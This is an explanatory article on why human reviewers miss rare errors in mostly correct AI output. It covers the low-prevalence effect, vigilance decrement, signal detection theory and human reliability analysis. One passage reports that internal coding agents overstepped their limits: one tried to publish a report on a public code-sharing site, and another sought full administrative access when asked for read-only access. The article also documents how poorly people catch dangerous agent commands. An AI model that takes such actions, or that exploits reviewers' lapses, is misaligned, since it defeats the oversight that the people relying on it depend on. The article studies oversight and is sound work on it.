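# Low-prevalence effects and vigilance decrement in human review of mostly correct AI output

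## The reviewer's task and how its errors are counted

In human review of AI output, a person approves or rejects what an AI system produces before it takes effect. The output may be a change to a program, a draft report, or an action proposed by an AI agent (a system that works through tasks on a computer by itself). If a reviewer sees 10,000 outputs and 1 in 1,000 is seriously wrong, the reviewer has to stop ten and let 9,990 through. Two effects from the psychology of attention make this harder. The low-prevalence effect is that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare than when they are common. The vigilance decrement is a decline in detection that can occur the longer a person keeps watch. Anyone who argues that an AI system is safe because a person checks it has to estimate how often that person misses errors, and the estimate depends on what is counted.

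Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in their preprint *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and they treat error detection, the reviewer's task, as one form of oversight. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warns that adding a human to a decision process does not by itself produce better outcomes.

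Anthropic's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a real example of the reviewer's task. In manual mode, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks the user's permission before it acts, and users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the proposed actions are probably harmless, but some are not. Inside Anthropic, one agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Another, asked to set up read-only access to billing, tried to use a role with full administrative control.

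To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published these figures to support replacing the prompts with an automated check. The testers worked in a test environment with no project of their own at risk, which may have made them careless. But they also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. The 13.6% rate comes from these testers on this task and shouldn't be assumed to hold for every reviewer of AI output.

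### Four counts

Each output is either wrong or fine, and the reviewer either flags it or passes it, so there are four possible results. The table gives the counts expected from a fairly capable reviewer of the 10,000 outputs, rounded to whole numbers.

| | Output is wrong | Output is fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flags it | 9 (hits) | 1,055 (false alarms) | 1,064 |
| Reviewer passes it | 1 (miss) | 8,935 (correct passes) | 8,936 |
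| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

*Prevalence* is the share of reviewed items that are targets, here 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. A target is an output that is wrong in a way the reviewer should catch. An error that nobody could find from the material on the screen is a problem for the system as a whole, but it should not be counted as a lapse of attention. A prevalence of 0.1% is not unusual. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of search experiments, put prevalence in cancer screening and airport baggage checks well below 1%.

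The *miss rate* is the share of the ten wrong outputs that the reviewer passes as correct. The *false alarm rate* is the share of the 9,990 correct outputs that the reviewer flags as wrong. Both are about 10% in the table. Because neither rate is calculated over all 10,000 outputs, both can stay the same when prevalence changes, but experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

Overall accuracy is the share of all 10,000 decisions that are right, and that denominator makes it nearly useless when errors are rare. The reviewer in the table decides 8,944 outputs correctly, an accuracy of 89.4%. A second reviewer who approves everything without reading it decides 9,990 correctly, an accuracy of 99.9%, but catches no errors. *GeoContext* (2026), a study of how AI models judge claims about where a picture was taken, rejects raw accuracy for the same reason. A model that always answers no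 is right on every trial where no is the correct answer, so its accuracy depends on how many of those trials the experimenters choose to include.

Approval rates have a similar defect, because a high rate can result from either excellent review of a good system or no review at all. A flawless reviewer of the 10,000 outputs would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through without reading. That may be true, but the approval rate alone doesn't establish it. The experiment with the dangerous command is much better evidence because the experimenters knew which prompt was bad.

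In ordinary work, nobody knows in advance which outputs are wrong. Flagged outputs get a second look, so someone will eventually count the 9 hits and the 1,055 false alarms. But the single miss is indistinguishable from the 8,935 correct passes until it causes harm. Even if all four counts were known, ten wrong outputs would be very few for estimating a miss rate, because one miss more or fewer changes the rate by ten percentage points.

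### Sensitivity and criterion

Of the 1,064 outputs that the reviewer flags in the table, only 9 are wrong, and somebody has to look into the other 1,055, which are false alarms. The reviewer could reasonably decide to flag fewer outputs. That would reduce the false alarms but let more errors through, even though the reviewer would be no worse at telling good outputs from bad. Signal detection theory separates this ability from the reviewer's readiness to say that something is wrong.

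The theory assumes that each output gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of a problem, measured on a single scale. A command that deletes files gives a lot of evidence, while a corrected spelling in a comment gives almost none. Wrong outputs give more evidence on average than correct ones, but the two kinds overlap because a correct output can look odd and a wrong one can look clean. In the simplest version of the theory, the evidence from each kind follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). The two curves have the same spread, but the one for wrong outputs is centered higher on the scale.

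*Sensitivity*, written d′ and read "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in units of their standard deviation. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the reviewer can only guess. The *criterion*, c, is the amount of evidence at which the reviewer starts to flag, measured from the midpoint between the two centres. A positive c means the reviewer needs more evidence than the midpoint before flagging, which produces more misses and fewer false alarms.

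The error rates follow directly. Put the midpoint at zero, so that the curve for fine outputs has its centre at −d′/2 and the curve for wrong outputs at +d′/2. The reviewer misses a wrong output when its evidence falls below c, and raises a false alarm when the evidence from a fine output lands above c. With Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x,

$$\text{miss rate} = \Phi(c - d'/2), \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = \Phi(-c - d'/2).$$

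With d′ = 2.5 and c = 0, both expressions equal Φ(−1.25), or about 0.106, so the reviewer misses about 10.6% of wrong outputs and flags about 10.6% of correct ones. The table of counts above uses these rates.

| Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c | Miss rate | False alarm rate | False alarms among 9,990 fine outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0 | 10.6% | 10.6% | 1,055 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 40.1% | 1.2% | 122 |
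| 0.5 | 0 | 40.1% | 40.1% | 4,009 |

The reviewers in the lower two rows miss the same share of errors for different reasons. With d′ = 2.5 and c = 1, the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from fine ones well enough but is reluctant to flag outputs. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that an observer can adjust the criterion to the payoffs, so this reviewer might respond to a change in the penalties for misses and false alarms. With d′ = 0.5, the reviewer can barely tell the two kinds of output apart. Urging this person to flag more would catch more errors but also push false alarms above 4,009. More time, better information or more expertise would help more.

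To find out which kind of reviewer one has, one runs the formulas backwards. Let H be the hit rate (one minus the miss rate), F the false alarm rate, and z the inverse of Φ. Then, in the form that *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives,

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

Estimating either sensitivity or criterion requires the false-alarm rate, F. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) makes this point in criticizing much of the research on vigilance, which has relied on the hit rate alone. A loss of sensitivity lowers hits and raises false alarms, whereas a more conservative criterion lowers both, so the change in false alarms distinguishes the two. If false alarms were already rare, they can't fall much further, and the two can no longer be distinguished.

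Anthropic's experiment runs into this difficulty, because the post gives no false alarm rate for the testers. Suppose it was 3%, the rate at which ordinary Claude Code users reject permission prompts. A hit rate of 13.6% then implies a d′ of about 0.8 and a c of about 1.5. If the false alarm rate was really 0.5%, the same hits imply a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about 1.8. The estimate of how well the testers could recognise a dangerous command nearly doubles, and not one of the 143 catches has changed. (Both false alarm rates are guesses, for illustration only.)

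Signal detection theory has already been applied to the oversight of AI. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies it to language models acting as overseers and compares two predictions. A long record of the steps behind a recommendation might make its flaws harder to spot, which would lower d′, or it might make the overseer more suspicious of everything, which would lower c.

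The equal spread of the two curves is an assumption that may not hold here. *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals* describes a version of the theory in which the spreads differ. AI errors could well fit that version better, since some are obvious and others almost invisible. If the centres stay 2.5 apart and the threshold stays at the midpoint, but the evidence from wrong outputs spreads twice as widely, the false alarm rate stays at 10.6% while the miss rate rises from 10.6% to 26.6%. A miss rate calculated from d′ and c is therefore less reliable than one from a direct count of misses.

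### From a miss rate to a safety claim

Engineers who assess nuclear plants and other hazardous installations have long quantified human failure, and their basic measure is the *human error probability*. O'Reilly's *Quantifying Human Error Probability (HEP)*, a textbook chapter, defines it as the probability that an error occurs when someone performs a given task. In a risk calculation, it is the probability that a person fails at a defined task when the task has to be done. A reviewer has to catch an error only when the output is wrong, so only wrong outputs count. If a reviewer checks 10,000 outputs, ten of which are wrong, and misses one of those ten, the estimated probability is 0.1. Dividing by all 10,000 reviews would give 0.0001, which is a thousand times too small.

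A miss rate is a proportion observed in past cases, so using it as a human error probability, which is about future cases, requires an argument that the conditions are similar.

*Credit* is the reduction in risk that a safety argument attributes to a human action. *Human Reliability Analysis* (2022), from Britain's nuclear regulator ONR, sets out when a plant operator may claim credit. There must be enough time for the action and enough information to diagnose the fault. Staff need suitable training and, at existing plants, written procedures that they follow in practice. ONR also expects evidence that the action is feasible and reliable enough, and expects any error probability to be based on an analysis of the task. A user who clicks through permission prompts in the middle of a project would have trouble meeting any of these conditions, even having enough time.

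For the reviewer of AI output, the claim under test has this form:

$$\text{rate of errors released} = \text{AI error rate} \times \text{reviewer's miss probability}.$$

With 1 wrong output in 1,000 and a miss probability of 10.6%, about 1 output in 9,500 is an error that gets through. In Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980), the analyst likewise first estimates how likely each error is and then how likely it is to go undetected or uncorrected. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the right rate only if every output the reviewer flags is then stopped or repaired. The miss probability must also apply to the errors this AI system makes and the conditions in which this reviewer works. A figure for easier errors, or for a fresh reviewer who expects errors, would underestimate how many get through.

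Improving either factor in the multiplication probably changes the other. If developers make an AI system ten times more reliable, the rate of released errors falls tenfold only if the reviewer keeps missing the same share of errors, and that share may rise when errors are ten times rarer.

The miss probability can rise because targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect) or because the reviewer has been watching for a long time (the vigilance decrement). People who watch for rare errors often do so for hours, so they face both. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a study of people who label data, reports that miss rates fell and false alarm rates rose as targets became more common. A reviewer in the first minute of a shift may already expect errors to be rare, but hasn't been watching long enough for the vigilance decrement to set in. To separate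 the effects, an experimenter has to vary prevalence at a fixed time on task, and compare early with late performance at a fixed prevalence. The drop from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers can't separate them, because someone who has approved 50 harmless prompts has been working for longer and also has 50 more reasons to expect the next one to be harmless.

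## Why rare targets are missed more often

Experimenters can isolate the effect of rarity by repeating the same kind of search and changing only how often a target is present. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had twelve people look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent grey photographs of objects on a noisy background. The searchers got feedback on their answers and played for points. They missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, about 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Their false alarm rate was about 0.03%.

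Two years later, Wolfe and a larger team had people look for guns and knives in simulated X-rays of baggage. Misses rose from about 20% at 50% prevalence to about 40% at 2%. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) report in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* that the main cause was a stricter criterion for deciding that a target was present. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found the effect in professionals too, so training doesn't remove it.

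Laboratory experiments seldom use a prevalence below 1%, because at 0.1% a person has to do 1,000 searches to see one target. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, avoided this problem by analysing millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players inspect bags. Of the game's 78 illegal items, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted those 30 items only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Detection closely followed the logarithm of frequency (adjusted R² = 0.92), so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered detection by roughly the same number of percentage points.

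The game data are weaker evidence about the effect of rarity itself than the experiments are, because they compare different items, and the rare ones may also have been harder to see. Some players may have missed rare items because they had seen them too seldom to know what to look for, not because they applied a strict criterion. This distinction may not matter much for a reviewer, because a kind of AI error that occurs once in 10,000 outputs is unfamiliar as well as rare.

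The game also shows that the frequency of each kind of target matters, as well as the overall frequency. Mitroff and Biggs give the example of mammography, where about 0.5% of cases contain cancer but one sign of it, architectural distortion, appears in fewer than 0.05%. Similarly, an AI system that is wrong in 1 output in 1,000 may make a dozen different kinds of error, each much rarer than that.

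### Two thresholds

The leading explanation comes from Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*. On their account, a searcher looks at items one at a time and makes two kinds of decision. The first is whether the evidence is strong enough to call the current item a target. If it is, the search ends with a "yes". If it isn't, the searcher decides whether to move on to another item or end the search with a "no". The point at which the searcher gives up is called the *quitting threshold*. When targets become rare, people demand more evidence for each item and also give up sooner.

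Stopping a search early and wrongly rejecting targets both raise the miss rate. Suppose a searcher gives up after looking at 70% of the items, in no particular order. They miss 30% of the targets even if they recognise every one they see. If they also wrongly reject 20% of the targets they see, the hit rate is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the miss rate is 44%.

Wolfe and Van Wert found that searchers' criterion and the time they took to say "no" varied with prevalence, but their sensitivity and the time they took to find a target that was present did not. At 98% prevalence, the highest level tested, searchers missed very few targets, raised many false alarms and became much slower to say "no". A model with a single criterion for the whole search doesn't fit these results.

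Counts of hits and false alarms can't easily separate early quitting from strict judgment. An item that nobody looks at produces neither a hit nor a false alarm, so early quitting lowers both rates, just as a stricter criterion does. Early quitting should also lower measured sensitivity (d′), though, because the searcher ignores some of the information. If a reviewer with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10% starts to read only 70% of each output, the rates fall to 63% and 7%, and d′ falls from 2.6 to 1.8. Most experiments find no such drop in d′, which suggests that stricter judgment accounts for more of the misses than early quitting does. But if the evidence from targets varies more than the evidence from non-targets, a stricter criterion raises the calculated d′, which could hide a loss from early quitting.

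Eye tracking gives more direct evidence because it shows whether the searcher looked at the target. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier eye-tracking studies, which found that searchers often never look directly at a rare target and, when they do, are more likely to reject it than if such targets were common. Both of Wolfe and Van Wert's thresholds would produce this pattern.

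Weaker guidance of attention could also contribute. People look first at items that resemble what they expect to find, so a searcher who hardly expects a gun may not be drawn to gun-like shapes. This is consistent with the eye-tracking studies, in which searchers took longer to first look at a rare target. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) attributes the effect to guidance rather than early quitting in searches where the display changes. An activation threshold is the priority an item must reach before the searcher attends to it.

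Searchers may also miss rare targets because they stop paying attention. Dewis and colleagues had 60 people search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, prevalence added little to their predictions.

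That result is surprising after two decades of work on criteria and quitting, and there are reasons to be careful with it. The models with and without a direct effect of prevalence differed only slightly. Response times also suggest that mind wandering is not the whole explanation, because people took longer to say "no" when their minds had wandered, but people who search for rare targets say "no" faster. Dewis and colleagues conclude that prevalence probably has some direct effect too.

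### Misses that searchers can correct

Someone who has answered "no" to fifty displays in a row may press "no" again before they finish searching. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that this accounts for most of the low-prevalence effect. In their view, searchers notice the rare target just after they have responded.

In one experiment, twenty young adults looked for tools among toys, clothing, birds, and fruits and vegetables. Tools appeared in 50%, 10% or 2% of the displays. Only ten of the participants could reverse their last answer, by pressing an extra key during the next display. Nobody got feedback, but before each set of 200 displays, participants saw a message with the expected prevalence: high, medium or low.

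| Prevalence | Misses without a correction key | Misses with the key, before corrections | Misses with the key, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

Before corrections, the two groups performed about the same. After corrections, the searchers with the key missed only 10% of the rarest targets, and about 94% of their corrections fixed a miss. The searchers without the key also seemed to notice some of their mistakes. They responded 161 milliseconds more slowly just after missing a rare target than just before, though they got no on-screen feedback about the miss.

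Fleck and Mitroff's experiment showed that letting searchers correct themselves removed much of the prevalence effect in this task. Their data don't quite support their stronger conclusion that prevalence doesn't influence errors when searchers can make corrections. After corrections, the miss rate still rose from 4% to 10%. The increase wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.23), but with ten people in the group, an increase of that size could easily fail to reach significance.

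Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 that, as their paper's title puts it, "even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed." Other evidence also counts against hasty key presses as a general explanation. Wolfe's team slowed searchers down with "speeding tickets" for answering too fast, which should have cured the problem if haste were the cause, but misses stayed fairly high. Fleck and Mitroff answered that the slowdown may have been too short to overcome the habit of saying "no", or that searchers may simply have started each search later. The eye-tracking results are harder for them to explain, because a searcher who never looked at the target probably wouldn't recognize it just after pressing the key. Lyu and colleagues add that hasty key presses ought to raise misses of obvious targets whenever targets are rare, but in their own experiments this happened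 under only some conditions.

Fleck and Mitroff were cautious about generalizing their result. Their searchers took less than three seconds per display, while a radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Noticing a mistake just after responding is therefore likely to be a problem for someone who approves an AI agent's actions with a single key dozens of times an hour, and less likely to be one for someone who reads a draft report. An undo key would help the person approving actions only if the action can still be stopped.

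### What an ideal observer would miss

It is sensible for people to say "no" more readily when targets are rare. The signal detection model in the previous section determines how much evidence they should require before saying "yes".

Let x be the evidence that an output gives and p the prevalence, and count costs relative to a correct decision. An ideal observer flags an output when passing it has the higher expected cost:

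$$P(\text{wrong}\mid x)\times \text{cost of a miss} \;>\; P(\text{fine}\mid x)\times \text{cost of a false alarm}.$$

Bayes' rule turns the two probabilities into the prevalence and the heights of the two bell curves at x, written f:

$$\frac{f_{\text{wrong}}(x)}{f_{\text{fine}}(x)} \;>\; \frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}.$$

For two normal curves with centres at ±d′/2 and a standard deviation of 1, the ratio on the left simplifies to e^(d′x). Taking logarithms and dividing by d′ gives the value of x above which the ideal observer flags, which is the criterion:

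$$c = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\!\left[\frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}\right].$$

At 50% prevalence, with misses and false alarms weighted equally, the logarithm and the criterion are both zero. Lower prevalence raises the criterion, and weighting misses more heavily lowers it. The table uses the reviewer from the previous section, with d′ = 2.5.

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Ideal criterion c | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
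|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| 10% | 1 | 0.88 | 35.5% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 1 | 1.84 | 72.2% | 0.10% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 2.76 | 93.5% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 99 | 0 | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 0.92 | 37.2% | 1.5% |

If misses and false alarms are equally bad and prevalence is 1%, the ideal observer therefore misses 72% of the targets. This policy minimizes the number of wrong decisions. In 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, it leads to about 72 misses and 10 false alarms, or 82 mistakes. Keeping the criterion at zero would lead to about 11 misses and 1,046 false alarms, or 1,057 mistakes.

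The low-prevalence effect may not be an error. Wolfe called the behaviour adaptive in Scientific American's *Tumors and concealed weapons beware*, using berry picking as his example. It makes sense to keep searching a bush that usually has berries and to move on from one that usually doesn't. The same reasoning applies to the quitting threshold. Another second of looking helps only if there is a target to find, and at the start of a search a target is 50 times as likely to be present at 50% prevalence as at 1%.

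The behaviour becomes an error when misses are much worse than false alarms and the searcher doesn't adjust for that. If a miss at 1% prevalence is as bad as 99 false alarms, the ideal criterion returns to zero and the ideal miss rate to 10.6%. A missed bomb or tumour is surely worse than 99 unnecessary bag checks or follow-up scans, and the same is true of some missed AI errors. But the consequences for the person checking often differ from those for the organisation that relies on the check. A programmer who rejects an agent's harmless command loses time at once, while the damage from a dangerous command is unlikely on any given occasion and may fall on somebody else. The programmer could be following the formula correctly but using the consequences for themselves instead of those for the organisation.

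People respond to rewards to some extent. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, found that unequal rewards helped people detect rare targets quickly and accurately. When reward and prevalence conflicted, however, prevalence had the stronger influence.

In Fleck and Mitroff's study, searchers without a correction key had average false alarm rates of 0.70%, 0.22% and 0.06% as tools became rarer. Based on these averages and the miss rates, d′ was roughly 3.7 at all three prevalences, while the criterion rose from about 0.6 to 1.0 to 1.4. An ideal observer with the same d′ who treated misses and false alarms as equally bad would have used criteria of 0, 0.6 and 1.0. The searchers were stricter than this ideal at every prevalence, although they shifted their criterion slightly less.

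The experimenters had told participants to keep moving, but also that it was imperative not to miss any tools. Someone who treated misses as worse than false alarms would have had a criterion below zero at 50% prevalence. Hasty key presses and early quitting may account for part of the difference, because the calculation counts them as strictness. The figures are also uncertain, because each false alarm rate is based on only four to seven false alarms.

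### Results across experiments

Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a prevalence of 40–60% and one of 1–30%. They measured each difference with Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages in standard deviations. For the criterion, g was −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). The negative value means people were stricter when targets were rare. This effect is very large for psychology, and the prediction interval of −3.50 to −0.10 implies that nearly all new studies would find a shift in the same direction.

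The analysis found no reliable change in sensitivity (g = 0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37). Individual studies sometimes find one, which is consistent with the wide prediction interval of −0.66 to 0.92. Overall, though, people who search for rare targets seem about as able to recognise them as people who search for common ones.

The g of −1.80 measures how far the criterion moved relative to how much searchers differ from one another. It is not the change in c itself, and it can't be converted into a miss rate, because two experiments with the same g could have quite different miss rates.

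Some evidence also suggests that the true shift is smaller. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when journals reject small studies with weak results. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the tasks are the likelier explanation, and point out that the effect is too large for unpublished studies to overturn. They seem right that the effect exists, but its size remains in doubt. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their conditions came with usable data. However, when a study tested the same people at both prevalences without reporting how their scores correlated, Caruso and colleagues used a method that understates the effect.

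The evidence is thinnest at very low prevalence, the range that matters most for reviewing AI output. Most of the low-prevalence conditions lay between 2% and 5%, and the analysis excluded conditions below 1%. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shift grew by 0.054 standard deviations for each percentage point of difference in prevalence. Extending that line from 2% down to 0.2%, a further 1.8 points, adds only about 0.1 standard deviations to the shift. The formula for the ideal observer gives a much larger increase because it depends on the logarithm of the odds. Going from 2% to 0.2% adds another 60% to the shift from 50% to 2%. Mitroff and Biggs's logarithmic curve also points to a continuing decline in detection. The straight line is therefore probably far too optimistic for outputs that are wrong 1 time in 1,000.

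### Feedback, and people who widen the category

Ishibashi, Kita and Wolfe (2011), in *The effects of local prevalence and explicit expectations on search termination times*, start from the premise that both the rise in misses and the quicker "no" must depend on some knowledge, conscious or not, of the current prevalence. Feedback after every answer is a good way to acquire that knowledge. In the pooled experiments, such feedback was associated with a criterion shift about 0.97 standard deviations larger, although the confidence interval was wide (0.08 to 1.86). Summaries at the end of a block made no reliable difference, but all six estimates for them came from one publication.

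Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, they made blue dots rarer for some participants, who began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This happened even when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer or paid them to stay consistent. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, people narrowed their definition of blue.

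Results were similar when participants judged whether 800 computer-generated faces were threatening. They were also similar when participants played members of an ethics board, read 240 descriptions of scientific studies, and decided whether researchers should be allowed to carry out each one. The ethics board task is the closest of these to reviewing AI output. As unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Levari and colleagues call this *prevalence-induced concept change*. In signal detection terms, the criterion becomes more lenient as targets become rare, whereas the low-prevalence effect makes it stricter.

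Lyu and colleagues tested whether feedback determines how people's judgments shift when targets become rare. They showed people blue and purple dots online, with blue dots making up half of the first 200 and a tenth of the next 400. Every participant did the task once with feedback after each dot and once without. Once blue dots had become rare, the 51 participants whose data were analyzed called fewer dots blue when they had feedback and more dots blue when they did not. A second experiment, with shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, gave similar results, except that people who had already done the task with feedback did not widen the category when they later did it without. They seem to have carried over what they had learned about the targets' rarity.

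Lyu and colleagues' explanation is that people track how often they say "yes" and, if they get feedback, how often they are wrong. When targets become rare, people say "yes" less often. Without feedback, they may take this drop as a sign that they have become too strict and compensate by saying "yes" more readily. People who get feedback learn to say "yes" less, because most mistakes are false alarms when most items contain no target.

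Results are less consistent when people search a display than when they judge one item at a time. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) had people search for a T among Ls, with a T in either 80% or 20% of the displays. At the lower prevalence, people missed more targets when they received feedback. Without feedback, false alarms increased but misses did not reliably change. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on spotting road hazards and identifying cancerous blood cells in which the low-prevalence effect likewise depended on feedback, although removing feedback did not reliably make people more willing to report a target.

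Yet Fleck and Mitroff's searchers got no feedback and still missed 31% of the rarest tools. They did know from a message before each set that tools would be rare, which may have had the same effect as feedback. That can't explain why participants in the study by Dewis and colleagues, who also got no feedback, missed more targets at 10% prevalence than at 50%. Feedback clearly changes the size of the effect, but withholding it doesn't reliably prevent the effect. Part of the reason may be that a broader idea of what counts as a target helps only with items the searcher has looked at. Someone who stops reading halfway through an output will miss an error in the second half.

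People who review AI output often find out quickly about their false alarms but not about most of their misses. If Lyu and colleagues are right that noticing false alarms makes people more reluctant to flag errors, this uneven feedback might produce a low-prevalence effect as strong as the one in the laboratory, where people hear about every mistake. The effect might even be stronger, because reviewers don't hear about the misses that would make them more willing to flag errors. The experiments described here mostly gave feedback on every answer or on none, and Lyu and colleagues note that the effects of incomplete feedback are unknown.

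## How detection changes with time on watch

Unlike the low-prevalence effect, the vigilance decrement takes time to develop. It became apparent during the Second World War, when British radar observers looked for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had good reasons to try hard, but they missed more of the blips on their screens as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked for research into the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth took it on, publishing *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* in 1948.

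Mackworth had observers watch a single hand move around a plain clock face for two hours. The hand moved in equal steps about once a second, and the observers had to report when it jumped two steps instead of one. These jumps came at irregular intervals, roughly 12 times in half an hour, so about 0.7% of movements were targets. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter for the US National Research Council, detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. In later experiments, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15 minutes.

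The Mackworth clock test is hard because each double jump is brief and the observer can't control the pace. An observer who looks away at the wrong moment misses the jump and can't go back to it. Many later experiments also use brief signals and a pace the observer can't control.

### What makes the decline larger

Detection depends heavily on the *event rate*, the number of items shown per minute, whether or not they are targets. People who see 30 items a minute detect a smaller proportion of targets than people who see 5, and their detection tends to fall more steeply. The difference remains when experimenters add targets to keep prevalence equal, so it isn't just the low-prevalence effect that comes from adding harmless items. Irregular timing also reduces detection, probably because people can't rest between items if they don't know when the next one will come.

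Detection also suffers when people have to compare each item with something they remember. Judging whether a line is longer than one seen earlier is harder to keep doing well than judging which of two lines on the screen is longer. A programmer who checks code against a half-remembered requirement is doing the first kind of task, and having the requirement open beside the code makes it more like the second.

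Parasuraman reported in 1979 that sensitivity declines over time when a high event rate is combined with a load on memory. See and colleagues pooled 42 vigilance studies in a 1995 meta-analysis and also found that the decline depended heavily on both factors. Outside these conditions, false alarms usually fall along with hits while sensitivity holds steady, which suggests a stricter criterion for reporting a target. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley likewise describe criterion shifts as common and losses of sensitivity as limited to fewer conditions.

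Detection is better and steadier when targets stand out. In one experiment with sounds, raising the volume halfway through the session increased detection for the rest of it. Targets that last longer are also easier to detect, although the benefit levels off at about four seconds.

People also miss a smaller share of targets when targets are more frequent. In simulated video surveillance described in Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats*, people missed about 45% of threats when only two occurred in two hours, and about 25% when threats were more frequent. People who practise with frequent targets do better than people who practise with rare ones, whichever frequency they face afterwards.

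Most of this evidence comes from simple judgments about brightness, length or movement. Results are much less consistent when people have to think about what they see, as a reviewer of AI output does. In 1984, Warm and colleagues showed people pairs of digits. Detection fell over time when the target was any pair that differed by no more than one, but gradually improved when the digits also had to add up to between 4 and 14. Other researchers couldn't reproduce the improvement. In experiments where people watched many displays at once, detection declined little or not at all over several hours, but people missed many targets throughout.

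### Competing explanations

According to *resource depletion theory*, detection declines because the effort of sustaining attention uses up a limited mental capacity faster than the watcher can restore it. People rate vigilance tasks as more demanding than mental arithmetic, their stress hormones rise, and in one study their reported fatigue rose by 120% in 40 minutes. But people can feel tired without having run out of mental capacity, and the theory doesn't specify how much capacity a task uses or how quickly that capacity returns. McCarley's *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) calls the theory qualitative and vague at best.

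A rival view is that people's attentional capacity stays the same but they stop applying it to the task. Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2015 that attention drifts towards unrelated thoughts as people lose control of it or decide that the task isn't worth the effort. If so, boredom would harm detection more than overload would, and detection should decline less in people who care about the result.

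The decline may also come from learning. Many experiments let people practise with frequent targets and then make targets rare in the main session. As people learn that targets are rare, they become less willing to report one. The lasting benefit of practice with frequent targets supports this explanation. If it is right, part of the vigilance decrement is the low-prevalence effect developing gradually, and a risk calculation that added a full penalty for each would count some misses twice.

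| Explanation | Hits over time | False alarms over time | What should reduce the decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity runs down | Fall | Rise | Rest, a slower pace, less to remember |
| Attention wanders | Fall | Rise if attention is partial, fall if people stop looking and answer "no" | Interest in the work, higher stakes |
| People learn that targets are rare | Fall | Fall | Practice at the true prevalence, or more frequent targets |

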